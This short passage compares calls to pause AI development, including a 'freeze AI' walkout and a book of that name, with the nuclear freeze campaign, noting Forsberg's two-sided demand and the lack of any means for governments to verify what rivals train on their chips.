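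*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) and the organizers of the October "freeze AI" walkout both recommend the nuclear campaign as a model. The campaign's most useful lesson may be Forsberg's decision to make the demand apply to both sides, which answered the charge that protesters wanted their own country to lose. The conditional pause applies the same idea to companies. But Forsberg wanted limits on large objects that satellites could often count, and the 1987 treaty added on-site inspections. Governments don't yet have an equivalent way to check what a rival is training on its chips.
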